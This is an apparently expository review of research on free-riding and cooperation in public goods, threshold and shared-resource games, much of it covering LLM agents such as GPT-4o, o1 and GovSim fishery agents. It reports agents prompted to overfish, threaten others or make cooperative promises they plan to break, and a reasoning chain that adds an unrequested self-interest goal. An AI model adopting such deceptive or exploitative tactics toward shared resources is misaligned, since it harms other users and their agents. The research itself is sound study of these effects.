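Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, found that on roads where delay rises linearly with traffic, a mixed population can have up to 1.5 times the delay of an all-selfish one. The worst case is an even split. With a selfish minority of 10%, the limit is 1.1 times. These limits are for the least favourable networks of the kind he studied, so the increase would be smaller on most real roads.

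On simpler networks, adding altruists never increases total delay. Hill and Brown proved this for networks built from roads in series and in parallel, provided that every driver can use every route and no possible route is closed. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) covers a simpler setting, where each player picks one resource and delays are linear. If everyone is selfish, total delay can be up to a third higher than the best possible. This maximum excess falls to 20% when half the players are altruists and to zero when all are.

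Restraint can fail similarly outside traffic. If one AI assistant holds back from a busy service, a more aggressive assistant may just use the freed capacity.

Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024) proved in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games* that, in games with two choices and very large populations, altruists can make things worse only if each additional cooperator adds more to the total than the one before. In their example, two cooperators earn 21 each and two defectors 20 each, but a cooperator and a defector together earn only 23, so the first cooperators lower the total. If about 47% of the population cooperates, no altruist can raise the total by switching, and average earnings are 20% lower than if everybody had defected. This outcome is fragile, because if a few more altruists cooperated, the other altruists would have reason to join them.

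### Thresholds, regrowth and exclusion

To estimate how much one selfish agent would lower the group's payoff, a designer can first check whether the benefit requires a minimum number of contributors and, if so, how many extra contributors the group has. If the agents use up a shared resource, the designer can then check how it recovers. A service's request limit may reset every minute regardless of earlier use, so overuse slows everybody down now but doesn't reduce later capacity. A fishery can take many seasons to recover, and a shared budget may never refill.

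Excluding members that don't contribute changes the incentive to defect, but it doesn't reduce the direct loss if one defects anyway. Suppose four players in the public goods game have 10 points each, the pot is doubled, and only contributors share it. If one player defects, the three contributors get 20 each and the defector keeps its own 10, which is half of what it would earn by contributing. The group still earns 70 instead of 80, the same as when the defector shares the pot.

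Partial exclusion can be enough. Contributors in this game would lose nothing by contributing if they could keep a third of what their own contribution produces and share the rest.

Biologists have found a natural version of this in yeast. Some cells make an enzyme that breaks table sugar into simpler sugars, and others eat those sugars without making the enzyme. *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory or "When not to think cooperation"* (2025) explains that 99% of the benefit drifts away from the cells that produce it, but the remaining 1% gives rare producers enough of an advantage to survive alongside the free-riders. In *Increased privatization of a public resource leads to spread of cooperation* (2024), cooperators spread when they could keep more of the resource. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of "Cheats" and "Co-Operators" Can Enable Maximal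 Group Benefit*, found that a yeast population with some free-riders can do better than one made up only of producers.

Dividing a shared stock has a stronger effect. If the four players in the common-pool game each had a private stock of 4 units that regrew by the same rule, a player who took half each round would collect 40 units over 20 rounds. A defector would take all 4 units in the first round and get nothing after that. The group would earn 124, compared with 115 when one defector overuses a common stock, and the defector would bear the whole loss. McKee and colleagues' separate apple patches offered some of this protection, because an agent that stripped one patch left the others intact, but it could then move on to the next.

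In a threshold game, however, exclusion can waste a benefit that contributors could share without losing any points. With two contributors out of four, the group earns 10 points if everybody receives the benefit. If only the contributors receive it, they still get 2 points each, but the other two get 1 each instead of 3, and the total drops to 6.

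## Whether cooperative members cut back when one defects

Most of the loss calculations so far assume that each member follows a fixed plan, but in practice members react to each other. Many are conditional cooperators, which contribute as long as enough others do and cut back when others give less. Among such members, one free-rider can lower the group's payoff by far more than its own missing contribution would.

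### How contributions unravel

In the same four-agent public goods game, each agent gets 10 points per round and the pot doubles. One agent never contributes. The other three contribute all 10 points in the first round, then match the group's average contribution from the previous round. The first-round average is 7.5, so the three contribute 7.5 each in the second round. That lowers the average to about 5.6, which they contribute in the third. Because the defector contributes nothing, the average is always a quarter lower than what the other three just contributed, so their contributions shrink by a quarter every round.

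| Round | Each of the three contributes | Each of the three earns | Defector earns | The group earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 15.0 | 25.0 | 70.0 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 13.8 | 21.3 | 62.5 |
| 3 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 18.4 | 56.9 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 11.6 | 14.7 | 49.5 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 10.4 | 11.1 | 42.3 |

By the tenth round, the group earns barely more than the 40 points it would earn if nobody contributed. The next table shows the totals over all ten rounds for this group and others. The gain from cooperation is a group's total minus the 400 points it would earn with no contributions.

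| What the members do | Gain from cooperation | Defector earns | Each other member earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four always contribute | 400 | – | 200 |
| One defects, three hold firm | 300 | 250 | 150 |
| One defects, three match the last average | 113 | 157 | 119 |
| One defects, three stop after round 1 | 30 | 115 | 105 |

When the three cooperative members match the average, the group loses 287 of its 400 points, 100 from the defector's missing contributions (the direct loss) and 187 from the other three members' cuts (the follow-on loss). The defector is ahead of where full cooperation would have put it for the first four rounds, but it falls behind in the fifth and ends 43 points short.

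Contributions keep falling because a cooperator can't withhold points from the defector alone. If one of the three cooperators withholds a point, it gains half a point and each of the other members loses half a point. The other two cooperators then see a lower average and cut back too.

Small changes to the rule greatly affect the result. If each of the three matched the average of only the other members' contributions, contributions would shrink by a third each round and the ten-round gain would be about 88 points.

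### How people respond to free-riders

Economists have measured how common this behaviour is among people. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a shared pot. Every contributed token paid 0.4 tokens to each member, or 1.6 in total. Each student filled in a table showing how much they would contribute for each possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. The researchers picked one member per group at random and used that member's table to set a real contribution, so careless answers could cost money. The students played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

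Half the students (22) were conditional cooperators, who contributed more when the others did. Thirteen, or about 30%, contributed nothing no matter how much the others gave. Another six matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. If 30% of people are free-riders, about three quarters of randomly formed groups of four will have at least one.

Only four of the 22 conditional cooperators matched the others' contributions exactly. Most of the rest tended to give slightly less, and just 12% of all the conditional cooperators' entries were higher than what the others gave. Fischbacher and colleagues suggested that this bias and the free-riders together explain why contributions in repeated games usually decline.

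In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) pooled answers from more than 7,000 participants across 17 replications and found that conditional cooperation was still the most common pattern.

It is less clear that free-riders cause the decline. In *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009), 140 people filled in the same kind of table and also played ten rounds, in new groups of four each time. Contributions fell in all six sessions. Before seeing each result, participants guessed what the others would give, and on average they nearly always gave less than they had guessed. Using simulations, the researchers concluded that cooperation would decline even without free-riders, because most people match others imperfectly.

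This effect can be large in the four-agent game. If nobody defects but each agent contributes only 90% of the previous round's average, the group gains about 261 points over ten rounds, less than the 300 that three firm contributors would produce with a defector in the group. Replacing one of the four imperfect cooperators with a defector lowers the gain to about 90, a loss of about 170 points.

### One bad apple

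To measure how free-riders affect the rest of their group, an experimenter has to identify them before the game begins. Otherwise, a conditional cooperator in a stingy group looks just like a free-rider, because both soon contribute nothing. In *One bad apple?*, de Oliveira, Croson and Eckel (2014) therefore identified each person's type before assigning people to groups.

An earlier draft, *One Bad Apple* (2009), describes the design. Participants filled in contribution tables online, and on a later day 102 people classified as either selfish or conditionally cooperative came to the laboratory. They played in groups of three. Each player had 20 tokens per round, and the pot was multiplied by 1.5. The groups stayed together for 15 rounds and covered every mixture, from three selfish members to none. Half the participants knew their group's mixture.

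In the first of these rounds, before anybody had seen a result, members of all-conditional groups contributed 12.0 tokens on average. The average was 8.7 with one selfish member in the group, 6.3 with two and 5.2 with three. These averages combine the groups that knew their mixture with those that didn't. The "selfish" participants had said in advance that they would contribute nothing or almost nothing, but they gave about a quarter of their tokens. A person's stated type is therefore only a rough guide to what they will do, much as a persona prompt is only a rough guide to what a language model will do.

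De Oliveira and colleagues found that, over the whole game, selfish members contributed less and also led the conditional cooperators in their group to contribute less. The cooperators' contributions fell further when the group had more selfish members. Telling people about their group's mixture did not change these results, which suggests that the cooperators were reacting to what their partners did rather than to what they were told about them.

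### Cutting back on suspicion alone

Cooperators may also cut back when nobody has defected. In *Group (Re-)formation in Public Good Games*, Grund, Harbring and Thommes (2016) had people play either in a fixed group or with new partners every round, then put people with different histories together in new, lasting groups. These histories affected cooperation only when one person used to changing partners joined people from fixed groups. Those groups cooperated significantly less than any other combination.

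The experimenters hadn't chosen this newcomer for being selfish. Grund and colleagues think the established members made an attribution error by taking the newcomer for a bad apple. This suspicion also led the established members to cooperate less well with each other. In further trials, certain information prevented the error.

Piatti and colleagues tested cooperative groups of fishing agents by adding a selfish newcomer. If language models react to newcomers as people do, some of the loss in such a test could come from the newcomer's arrival rather than from its selfishness. Researchers could measure how much by adding a newcomer as cooperative as the existing members to some groups.

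A more recent experiment found a similar effect from the mere possibility that others are using AI. In April 2026, Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, had 241 people play the game from the Zurich study once, in groups of four. Some participants couldn't use AI and knew that the same ban applied to their whole group. Others had the same ban but learned that it might not apply to everyone else. The first set contributed 9.53 of their 20 tokens on average and the second 7.39, a fall of about 22%. (The paper gives 29%, which is the same gap as a percentage of the lower figure.)

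If all four members of a group cut back by that much, the pot loses 8.6 tokens, almost as much as it would lose if one average member became a free-rider and contributed nothing.

The result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.042) and comes from a single round. In a longer game, participants could have found out whether their suspicion was justified.

Atella-Suri and Kube also examined how participants' preferences and beliefs had changed. The share of conditional cooperators was similar (80%, against 73% under the full ban), but they responded less strongly to what others gave. Participants also felt less close to partners who might be using AI. Their forecast of what the others would contribute fell only slightly, from 7.8 tokens to 7.3, while their estimate of what the others would consider appropriate fell from 8.6 to 6.6. The change in behaviour seems to reflect a weaker sense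 of a shared norm more than a fear of being exploited, although the experiment can't establish which belief caused it.

*Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) concludes instead that behaviour rather than identity drives cooperation in groups that mix people and AI agents. The two findings may be compatible, because people in a one-round game have no earlier behaviour to judge and can rely only on what they know about their partners.

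### GPT-4o and o1 in the same group

The closest AI counterpart to the bad-apple experiment is the study by Li and Shirado, who mixed the cooperative GPT-4o with the reasoning model o1. They ran all five possible groups of four, from four GPT-4o agents to four o1 agents, 100 times each. Each game lasted ten rounds at ten times the stakes, and in each round an agent contributed either all of its 100 points or none. After each round, it learned how many of the others had contributed and what it had earned. The agents didn't know how many rounds they would play.

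Groups made up only of GPT-4o contributed at an extremely high rate throughout, while groups made up only of o1 contributed about 20% of the time. In mixed groups, cooperation was lower when there were more o1 agents. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o started at 95% and o1 at 20%. The group's overall rate fell from 57.5% at the start to below 50% by the end.

This decline was a reaction to o1. The all-GPT-4o groups kept contributing over the same number of rounds of the same game, so GPT-4o wasn't simply learning over time that defecting earns more. Cooperation among the people in Zurich, by contrast, would have declined even without free-riders.

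The two-and-two groups also give a rough estimate of the two kinds of loss. An all-GPT-4o group gained about 393 points a round from cooperation. With two o1 agents, the expected gain in the first round was 230, so the direct loss was about 163. By the end, the gain had dropped below 200, a further loss of at least 30 points a round.

That further loss is small because o1 became more cooperative, which partly offset GPT-4o's cutback. The two models' contribution rates moved closer together. If both ended at about 50%, the GPT-4o agents were contributing 90 points a round less than at the start and the o1 agents 60 points more. A scripted defector would not have offset any of GPT-4o's cutback.

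Over ten rounds, all-GPT-4o groups earned 3,932 points and all-o1 groups earned 740. These totals must be gains above the points the agents received, because four agents with 100 points in each of ten rounds would have 4,000 points even if they never contributed. Full cooperation would add another 4,000. On that reading, the GPT-4o groups achieved 98% of the possible gain and the o1 groups 18.5%, which fits their contribution rates.

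In Li and Shirado's study, a group with no o1 agents earned 3,932 points and a group of only o1 agents earned 740. That difference matches the often-repeated claim that selfish or reasoning agents cut a group's earnings by 81%, though Li and Shirado don't give that percentage. The 81% therefore doesn't measure the effect of one o1 agent joining a cooperative group, or of any mixture. If the initial points are counted as earnings, the difference is only 40%.

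Even a full defector in a group of four directly removes only a quarter of the gain, so one o1 agent could not have caused the 81% loss by itself. The three GPT-4o agents would also have had to withhold most of their contributions.

Within mixed groups, the o1 agents earned more than their partners, but groups with more o1 agents earned less. According to Li and Shirado, the loss of cooperation ultimately reduced even individual agents' earnings.

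GPT-4o and o1 could differ in many ways besides reasoning, so Li and Shirado also tested GPT-4o with and without reasoning in a single round. When they asked it to work through the problem in steps before choosing, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33% at 15 steps, and most of the drop came by five or six steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer also cut cooperation by more than half. In one five-step chain, the last step introduced a goal nobody had given the model, to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest".

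### Newer models

GPT-4o and o1 are old models, and Tewolde and colleagues found that newer ones defect in one-off games with or without extended reasoning. Agents that never start cooperating have no cooperation to cut back, so adding a dedicated free-rider to a group of them would lower the collective payoff only a little further.

Some recent models still lean towards cooperation, at least when they advise someone else. Atella-Suri and Kube posed as participants in their own experiment and asked two chatbots 100 times each how much to contribute. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended zero in 95 cases. Gemini 3 Fast recommended zero in 43 and the full 20 tokens in 54. When asked for advice on the contribution table, ChatGPT recommended contributing nothing, whatever the others did, in 86% of cases. Gemini did so in 43% and recommended matching the others' average in 54%.

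Gemini's advice thus divided between free-riding and conditional cooperation roughly as people do. Users who followed it could end up in the same downward spiral, even if none of them asked for selfish advice. If everyone in a group followed ChatGPT's advice, there would be little cooperation from the start.

But one-off games are weak evidence of how an agent will respond to a free-rider over many rounds, when even a selfish agent may contribute if it expects its partners to reciprocate.

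### Members that never cut back

Conditional cooperators who give less in response to a defector might also give more in response to a generous member. Suppose one of the three cooperators in the four-agent game contributes all 10 points in every round, while the other two match the previous average. Contributions fall at first, then level off with the two matching agents giving about 5 points each. Over ten rounds, the group gains 220 points from cooperation, nearly twice the 113 it gains when all three match.

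*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with "anchoring agents", which are scripted to contribute everything in every round. Each group had ten members, including zero, one or two anchors. The rest ran on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. Each member started with 10 tokens and decided in each of ten rounds what share of its wealth to contribute. The pot tripled, and members carried their earnings into the next round. The researchers also varied whether agents saw each member's contribution or only the average, and whether agents knew when the game would end. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 108 games.

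Without anchors, contributions started at about 55% of wealth and fell by about 3 percentage points a round. One anchor almost stopped the decline, and two turned it into a rise of about 1 point a round. Showing everyone's individual contributions helped about as much as one anchor. GPT-4.1 contributed the most at first and then cut back fastest when there were no anchors, while Gemini was the most likely to raise its contributions as the game went on.

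Because wealth compounds in this game, cutting contributions by even a few percentage points a round greatly reduces final wealth. If all members contribute the same share, a group that keeps contributing 55% for ten rounds ends up with more than four times the wealth of a group that starts at 55% and drops 3 points each round.

The agents followed the anchors less closely than simple matching would predict. If each had copied the previous round's average, a group with two anchors would have climbed from 55% to about 94% by the tenth round. The estimated trend would bring it only to about 66%. Hu and colleagues found that the agents fell short because, with two anchors present, they underestimated how much the others would give and contributed less relative to their own estimates. They were partly free-riding on the anchors, although their contributions still rose overall.

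To see whether the effect lasted, the researchers then had each agent play a single round with nine strangers and no anchors, keeping only a summary of its beliefs from the earlier game. Contributions depended much more on the model than on the earlier game. Gemini stayed generous, DeepSeek-V3 gave about 4 of its 10 tokens, and GPT-4.1 gave very little. Agents that had played with anchors generally contributed no more than those that hadn't. The exception was GPT-4.1 after a game with two anchors and visible individual contributions, when it gave about 2 tokens more than would otherwise be expected.

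Hu and colleagues conclude that the agents had complied with their surroundings without adopting a cooperative norm. That may be right, but the test was hard, because a conditional cooperator decides by what its partners do, and here it knew nothing about them. The people in the Zurich experiments might not have passed either. In practice, anchors have to stay in a group of agents for as long as their help is needed.

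The experiment also had no dedicated free-rider, so it shows that anchors can slow an ordinary decline but not how well they would hold up against an agent that never contributes. The four-agent example suggests that a firm contributor keeps the group's payoff up but also makes defection profitable again. With one firm contributor in the group, the defector earns 210 points over ten rounds, more than the 200 it would get under full cooperation. When all three partners match the average, it earns 157. The firm contributor earns only 110 points, the least of anyone in the group, so a user who looked only at their own agent's earnings would have good reason to replace it.

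## One overuser among agents that share a resource

A shared stock that regrows can magnify the harm from one overuser. Most experiments on this with language models use the same simulated lake.

### How GovSim works

The lake is part of GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse*. Five agents play fishermen. The lake starts with 100 tons of fish, the most it can hold, and each month has five steps:

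1. Each agent decides privately how many tons to catch.
2. The simulation carries out all the catches at once. If the agents ask for more fish than there are, it hands them out one ton at a time, at random, until the lake is empty.
3. A moderator announces how much each agent caught.
4. The agents discuss the results in a group chat, where they can propose limits or challenge each other.
5. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons.

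If the stock falls below 5 tons, the fishery collapses for good. Otherwise the game ends after 12 months.

Five agents can take 50 tons from a full lake every month, because the 50 tons they leave double to 100. That gives each agent 10 tons a month and 120 over the year, which GovSim treats as the maximum. If the agents empty the lake in the first month, they get 20 tons each on average and nothing after that.

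Ordinary GovSim agents are also self-interested. They are instructed to maximise their own long-run income, so they have a reason to protect the lake for future fishing. The selfish agents in the experiments below differ from them partly in being less patient.

Piatti and colleagues also wrote two versions with the same arithmetic. In one, shepherds share a pasture, and in the other, factory owners pollute a river they share. Of the 15 models they tested in 2024, GPT-4o did best, with groups that lasted all 12 months in 53% of runs across the three scenarios. Groups of smaller models such as Llama 3 8B never got past the first month.

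Newer models do better but still don't reliably preserve the fishery. Rehm tested eight of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026). In Rehm's version of the fishery, an agent drops out if its catch and savings can't cover a monthly need of 7 units. Groups that couldn't make binding rules lasted about 10 of the 12 rounds on average, although Rehm hadn't deliberately added a selfish member to any of them. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes similar overuse of a shared energy reserve, also without singling out a selfish member.

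### A greedy newcomer

In Piatti and colleagues' newcomer test, four GPT-4o agents shared a resource for three months before a profit-seeking fifth joined. The researchers told the original four to care about their village and its people. They told the newcomer that it didn't care whether any fish were left in the future and was willing to break the rules.

The table compares these groups with ordinary groups of five GPT-4o agents. Each figure is an average over five runs.

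| Scenario | Months, ordinary group | Months, with newcomer | Units per agent, ordinary group | Units per agent, with newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fishery | 12.0 | 12.0 | 71.4 | 81.0 |
| Pasture | 6.6 | 4.4 | 57.9 | 11.5 |
| Pollution | 9.2 | 3.4 | 68.8 | 12.0 |

The fishery survived the selfish newcomer in every run. In one run, the newcomer took a very large catch in its first month, then cut back over the following months as the cooperative members drew it into their discussions and partly won it over.

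The fishery groups caught more fish with the newcomer than without it. Ordinary GPT-4o groups were too cautious and caught only about 60% of what the lake could sustain, so the newcomer may have taken fish that the others would have left unused. (The paper's table shows a loss for the fishery, but its baseline of 108.8 tons matches GPT-4 Turbo's result, not GPT-4o's.) In some versions of the game, agents can also starve if they catch too little. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), groups of smaller models often lasted longer when the agents started out selfish, and altruistic groups sometimes starved.

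The pasture and the river collapsed sooner with a newcomer, but the lost earnings in the table are probably too high. A group has to take at least 95 units to bring a stock of 100 below 5, an average of 19 for each of five members, so the averages of 11.5 and 12.0 can't include everything the agents took. The survival times are better evidence, but the groups also differed in a second way, because the agents in the ordinary groups had no instruction to care about their village.

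### "What if everybody did that?"

Piatti and colleagues used universalization, an idea from moral philosophy, to make the long-term effects of overfishing clearer to the agents. Universalization means judging an action by asking what would happen if everybody did it.

The researchers added one sentence to each agent's memory. In the fishery, they wrote that the fish population would shrink the next month if every agent caught more than a certain number of tons. That number was the highest catch per agent that the lake could sustain at that point, which was 10 tons when the lake was full.

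On average, this sentence extended survival by four months and raised earnings by 29 units per agent. In the fishery, groups of Llama 3 70B and Claude 3 Haiku lasted the full 12 months instead of one. But Llama 3 70B still used up the pasture in the first month.

The sentence gives agents a number they would otherwise have to calculate, so the improvement may come more from the arithmetic than from moral reasoning. The number would help an agent that wants to preserve the lake but doesn't know how. An agent like the newcomer, which doesn't care about the lake's future, could read the same sentence and still overuse the lake. Piatti and colleagues tried the prompt only in groups without a selfish member.

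*Kant-Q* (2026) describes a learning rule that builds the question into training. The rule is based on Kantian equilibrium, a state in which no agent would be better off if everybody changed their behaviour in the same way. In a simplified GovSim fishery, five agents trained with this rule lasted all 12 months and each collected the maximum of 120 tons. This result depends on the whole group learning this way, but a user who wants an advantage has no reason to train an agent with this rule.

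### One uncooperative agent in a group of four

Kulshreshtha and colleagues put one of their planned defectors in each GovSim group from the start. The plans covered six kinds of conduct:

- **Greedy exploitation:** the agent takes as much as it can every round.
- **First-mover advantage:** it takes a large share early, so the others have to accept what remains.
- **Threat:** it demands 25 units a round and threatens to take everything if anyone objects.
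- **Panic buying:** it grabs early for fear of a shortage.
- **Deception:** it makes cooperative promises but plans to break them.
- **Punishment:** it overuses the stock only after somebody else exceeds a limit.

The researchers compared all six in the fishery, using GPT-4.1-mini. Greedy exploitation and first-mover advantage destroyed the stock fastest, followed by threats and panic buying. Groups with a deceptive member lasted longer, and those with a punisher lasted longest.

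The researchers also tested six models. In the next table, the figures for groups with an uncooperative member are averages over all six kinds of behavior.

| Model | Rounds, all cooperative | Rounds, one uncooperative | Units per agent, all cooperative | Units per agent, one uncooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 | 120.0 | 55.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 | 120.0 | 47.7 |
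| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 | 58.0 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 | 51.4 | 22.7 |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 | 4.6 | 62.3 | 20.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

With both GPT models, one uncooperative agent reduced the group's earnings by more than half. Of the groups with such an agent, a fifth of those using GPT-5-mini lasted the full 12 rounds, but none of those using GPT-4.1-mini did.

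The group size in these figures is unclear. Four agents that emptied a stock of 100 in the first round would average 25 units each, but the Mistral-7B groups averaged 20. That average would fit a group of five, which would make the defector one member in five.

The stock can collapse even if the others don't copy the defector. Suppose the defector takes 25 units a round from a stock of 100 and each of the others keeps taking 10. In a group of four, the stock falls to 90, then 70, then 30, and the agents use up the rest in the fourth round. In a group of five, it runs out in the third. Average earnings in the group of four would be about 49 units, close to the 47.7 that Kulshreshtha and colleagues measured with GPT-4.1-mini. The match is partly luck, since their figure covers all six kinds of conduct, but the example shows that earnings can drop this much without the others copying the defector.

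### How much of the damage comes from self-interest

A greedy agent that follows this plan also hurts itself. It ends up with about 83 units in the four-agent example and about 52 in the group of five, but would have earned 120 as an ordinary member of a cooperative group. An agent would follow the plan anyway because Kulshreshtha and colleagues' greedy prompt tells it to deplete the resource as quickly as possible, as well as to maximise its own total.

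An agent that served its user well over 12 rounds would take somewhat more than its share without exhausting the stock. The experiment therefore measures the harm a reckless or hostile agent can do, and probably overstates the harm from one that merely looks after its user. An agent that needs a resource only once, though, may well serve its user best by emptying it.

Averaging the six kinds of conduct also hides large differences between them. A punisher takes only a modest share as long as its partners all respect the limit, so it does no harm in a group that was already cooperating. Including it makes the average harm smaller, and a group with an openly greedy member would do worse than the average of 5.2 rounds.

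The weaker models' results are also harder to interpret, because only the two GPT models preserved the resource in every cooperative run. With Llama 3.3 70B, most groups failed even without a defector, so the defector mainly sped up a collapse that was already likely. With Mistral-7B, the defector made no difference to survival or earnings.

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, Borah (2026) gave one agent the opportunity to overuse a shared resource, but no plan for doing so and no instruction to be selfish. Groups of four agents shared a pool that doubled each round, for up to 12 rounds. In some games, one agent was a "boss" who chose last, after seeing what the others took. In others, that agent was a "king" who also chose last but could take everything that was left.

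GPT-5 groups lasted all 12 rounds when members had equal power and when they had a boss. With a king, they lasted 3.8 rounds on average, and their total payoff fell from 925 to 185. GPT-4o groups survived with either a boss or a king. Across six models, the total payoff fell by an average of 32% with a boss and 68% with a king.

So a group can suffer losses as severe as those in Kulshreshtha and colleagues' study even if nobody writes a destructive plan. But the king had far more power than an ordinary user's agent would, and results were much better with a boss, which suggests that limiting each agent's share prevents part of the damage. GovSim has no such limit, so an agent can ask for the whole lake.

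### A weaker model among stronger ones

Curvo and colleagues got a more hopeful result by mixing models in the GovSim fishery. They combined GPT-4o-mini, whose groups always emptied the lake in the first month, with DeepSeek-V3 or GPT-4 Turbo, whose groups always lasted the year. They ran each combination three times.

| Group | Average months | Tons per agent | Runs that lasted 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
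| 5 DeepSeek-V3 | 12.0 | 119.4 | 3 of 3 |
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 | 95.9 | 3 of 3 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o-mini | 6.3 | 43.1 | 1 of 3 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 24.0 | 0 of 3 |
| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o-mini | 1.3 | 23.6 | 0 of 3 |
| 5 GPT-4o-mini | 1.0 | 20.0 | 0 of 3 |
| 5 GPT-4 Turbo | 12.0 | 120.0 | 3 of 3 |
| 4 GPT-4 Turbo, 1 GPT-4o-mini | 3.7 | 32.3 | 0 of 3 |

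When one GPT-4o-mini agent was grouped with four stronger agents, it overfished in the first month and cut back after the first discussion. In one run, the four DeepSeek agents caught 10 tons each and GPT-4o-mini caught 20. One of the DeepSeek agents then asked it why, the group settled on a limit of 10 tons, and GPT-4o-mini took 10 the next month. With two GPT-4o-mini agents in the group, both still cut back after talking to the others, but two of the three runs collapsed, one after three months and the other after four.

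When most agents in a group were GPT-4o-mini, the others rarely had a chance to persuade them to harvest less. In GovSim, the first harvest comes before the first discussion, and the lake was usually empty by the time the discussion began.

A single early mistake can do lasting harm if the group doesn't adjust for it. In the conversation above, the agents had caught 60 tons in the first month, so the lake recovered only to 80 tons, enough to sustain a catch of 8 tons per agent, not 10. One DeepSeek agent defended the 10-ton limit with a calculation for a full lake, and the group overfished again in the second month. If all five had stuck to the limit, the stock would have fallen from 80 to 60 to 20, and they would have emptied the lake in the fourth month.

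The DeepSeek groups avoided this, and Curvo and colleagues report that the stronger agents caught less than usual when they needed to prevent a collapse. The groups with four GPT-4 Turbo agents lasted 3.7 months on average, about as long as a group that kept to the 10-ton limit would have, though they may have failed in another way. Their earnings fell from 120 tons per agent to 32.3, a bigger drop than the planned defectors caused with GPT-4.1-mini. The exact figures aren't very reliable because each combination was run only three times, but an agent can clearly ruin a fishery without having a selfish goal.

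GPT-4o-mini was less capable than its partners but no more selfish. It told the others it had thought 20 tons was a good balance between its own catch and the future of the lake. It could also restrain itself once it knew how much was too much. When Curvo and colleagues gave groups made up only of GPT-4o-mini the universalization sentence, which contains a fact about the lake and no new goal, the groups lasted 12 months instead of one, and each agent's total catch rose from 20 tons to 120.

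A deliberate overuser already knows the limit, and it can gain by exceeding it if the other agents take less to compensate. Suppose one agent takes 20 tons every month and the other four share 30 tons to keep the lake full. The group still catches 600 tons over the year, the same as under full cooperation, but the overuser gets 240 tons and each of the others gets only 90. By taking less to protect the lake, the others also give the overuser a reason to continue.

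## Selfish share, group size and the spread of self-interest

Most experiments so far have used groups of ten or fewer. In practice, hundreds of AI assistants may share a service, and their users can switch to whatever setup seems to work better for other people. The loss in collective payoff then depends on how many members are selfish, how large the group is, and whether the selfish share grows.

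The table gives baseline welfare efficiency, in percent, for the three games that Willis and colleagues used, with a group of 64 over 20 rounds. The baseline assumes that each member either always cooperates or always defects.

| Share that defects | Public goods game | Threshold game | Shared stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 75 | 95 |
| A quarter | 75 | 87 | 65 |
| Half | 50 | 100 | 14 |
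| Three quarters | 25 | 12 | 4 |
| All | 0 | 24 | 0 |

In the public goods game, the collective payoff falls steadily as the share of defectors rises. In the threshold game, groups do best with the 32 contributors they need and worst with 31. Even a group of all defectors does better than that, scoring 24. With a shared stock, the score falls by 30 points when the first quarter of the group defects and by another 51 when the second quarter does.

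### Mixed groups of up to 256 agents

Real strategies react to what others do, so the actual losses can be larger or smaller. Willis and colleagues tested this with Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. For each game, each model wrote 512 strategies under a collective instruction and 512 under a selfish one, for a total of 9,216 across all models and games. They then formed groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, each using one model's strategies. They tried mixtures from all selfish to all collective and ran each one 200 times with newly drawn strategies.

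In the public goods game, the payoffs of Claude and GPT groups collapsed only when the share of collective strategies dropped to about 40%. A selfish minority therefore lowered the total payoff without causing a collapse. Groups of only selfish GPT strategies earned almost the lowest total the game allows. Gemini groups did well even when every member was selfish, mainly because Gemini's selfish strategies were far more likely to contribute in the first round.

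Willis and colleagues print in full two strategies that help explain such a collapse, the ones closest to the average of GPT's collective and selfish sets. The collective strategy contributes in the first round, and afterwards whenever at least half the group contributed in the previous round. The selfish strategy defects in the first two rounds and the last. In between, it contributes if at least half the others have been contributing.

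Suppose a group of 64 uses only these two strategies. With 48 collective and 16 selfish members, everybody contributes from the third round to the nineteenth, and efficiency is 96%. Efficiency would have been 75% if the selfish members had never contributed. With 32 members of each type, efficiency is still 92.5%. But if one more collective member turns selfish, only 31 members contribute in the first round, which is too few for either strategy to contribute again, and efficiency drops to 2.4%.

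In this example, each additional selfish agent lowers the collective payoff only slightly, until one more wipes out almost all of it. A developer who tested a group with only a few selfish members would see no sign that adding more would cause a collapse. The fall was probably less abrupt in the experiment itself, because each group combined many strategies with different cut-offs.

In the threshold game, groups did best when about half of their strategies were collective, as expected from the baseline. When most members were selfish, payoffs fell faster in larger groups.

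In the shared-stock setting, Gemini groups of four did well whatever their mix of selfish and collective members, but in groups of 64, efficiency was only 50% even with no selfish members. Claude and GPT groups did well at every size when all members were collective, but with a selfish majority they did worse as the group grew.

Willis and colleagues used four words for the collective instruction, one of which was "collective". For all three models, the shared-stock strategies written under that word were closer to the selfish strategies than to those written under the other three. About a quarter of the supposedly cooperative members in this game may therefore have behaved more like selfish ones.

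### Small groups as a guide to large ones

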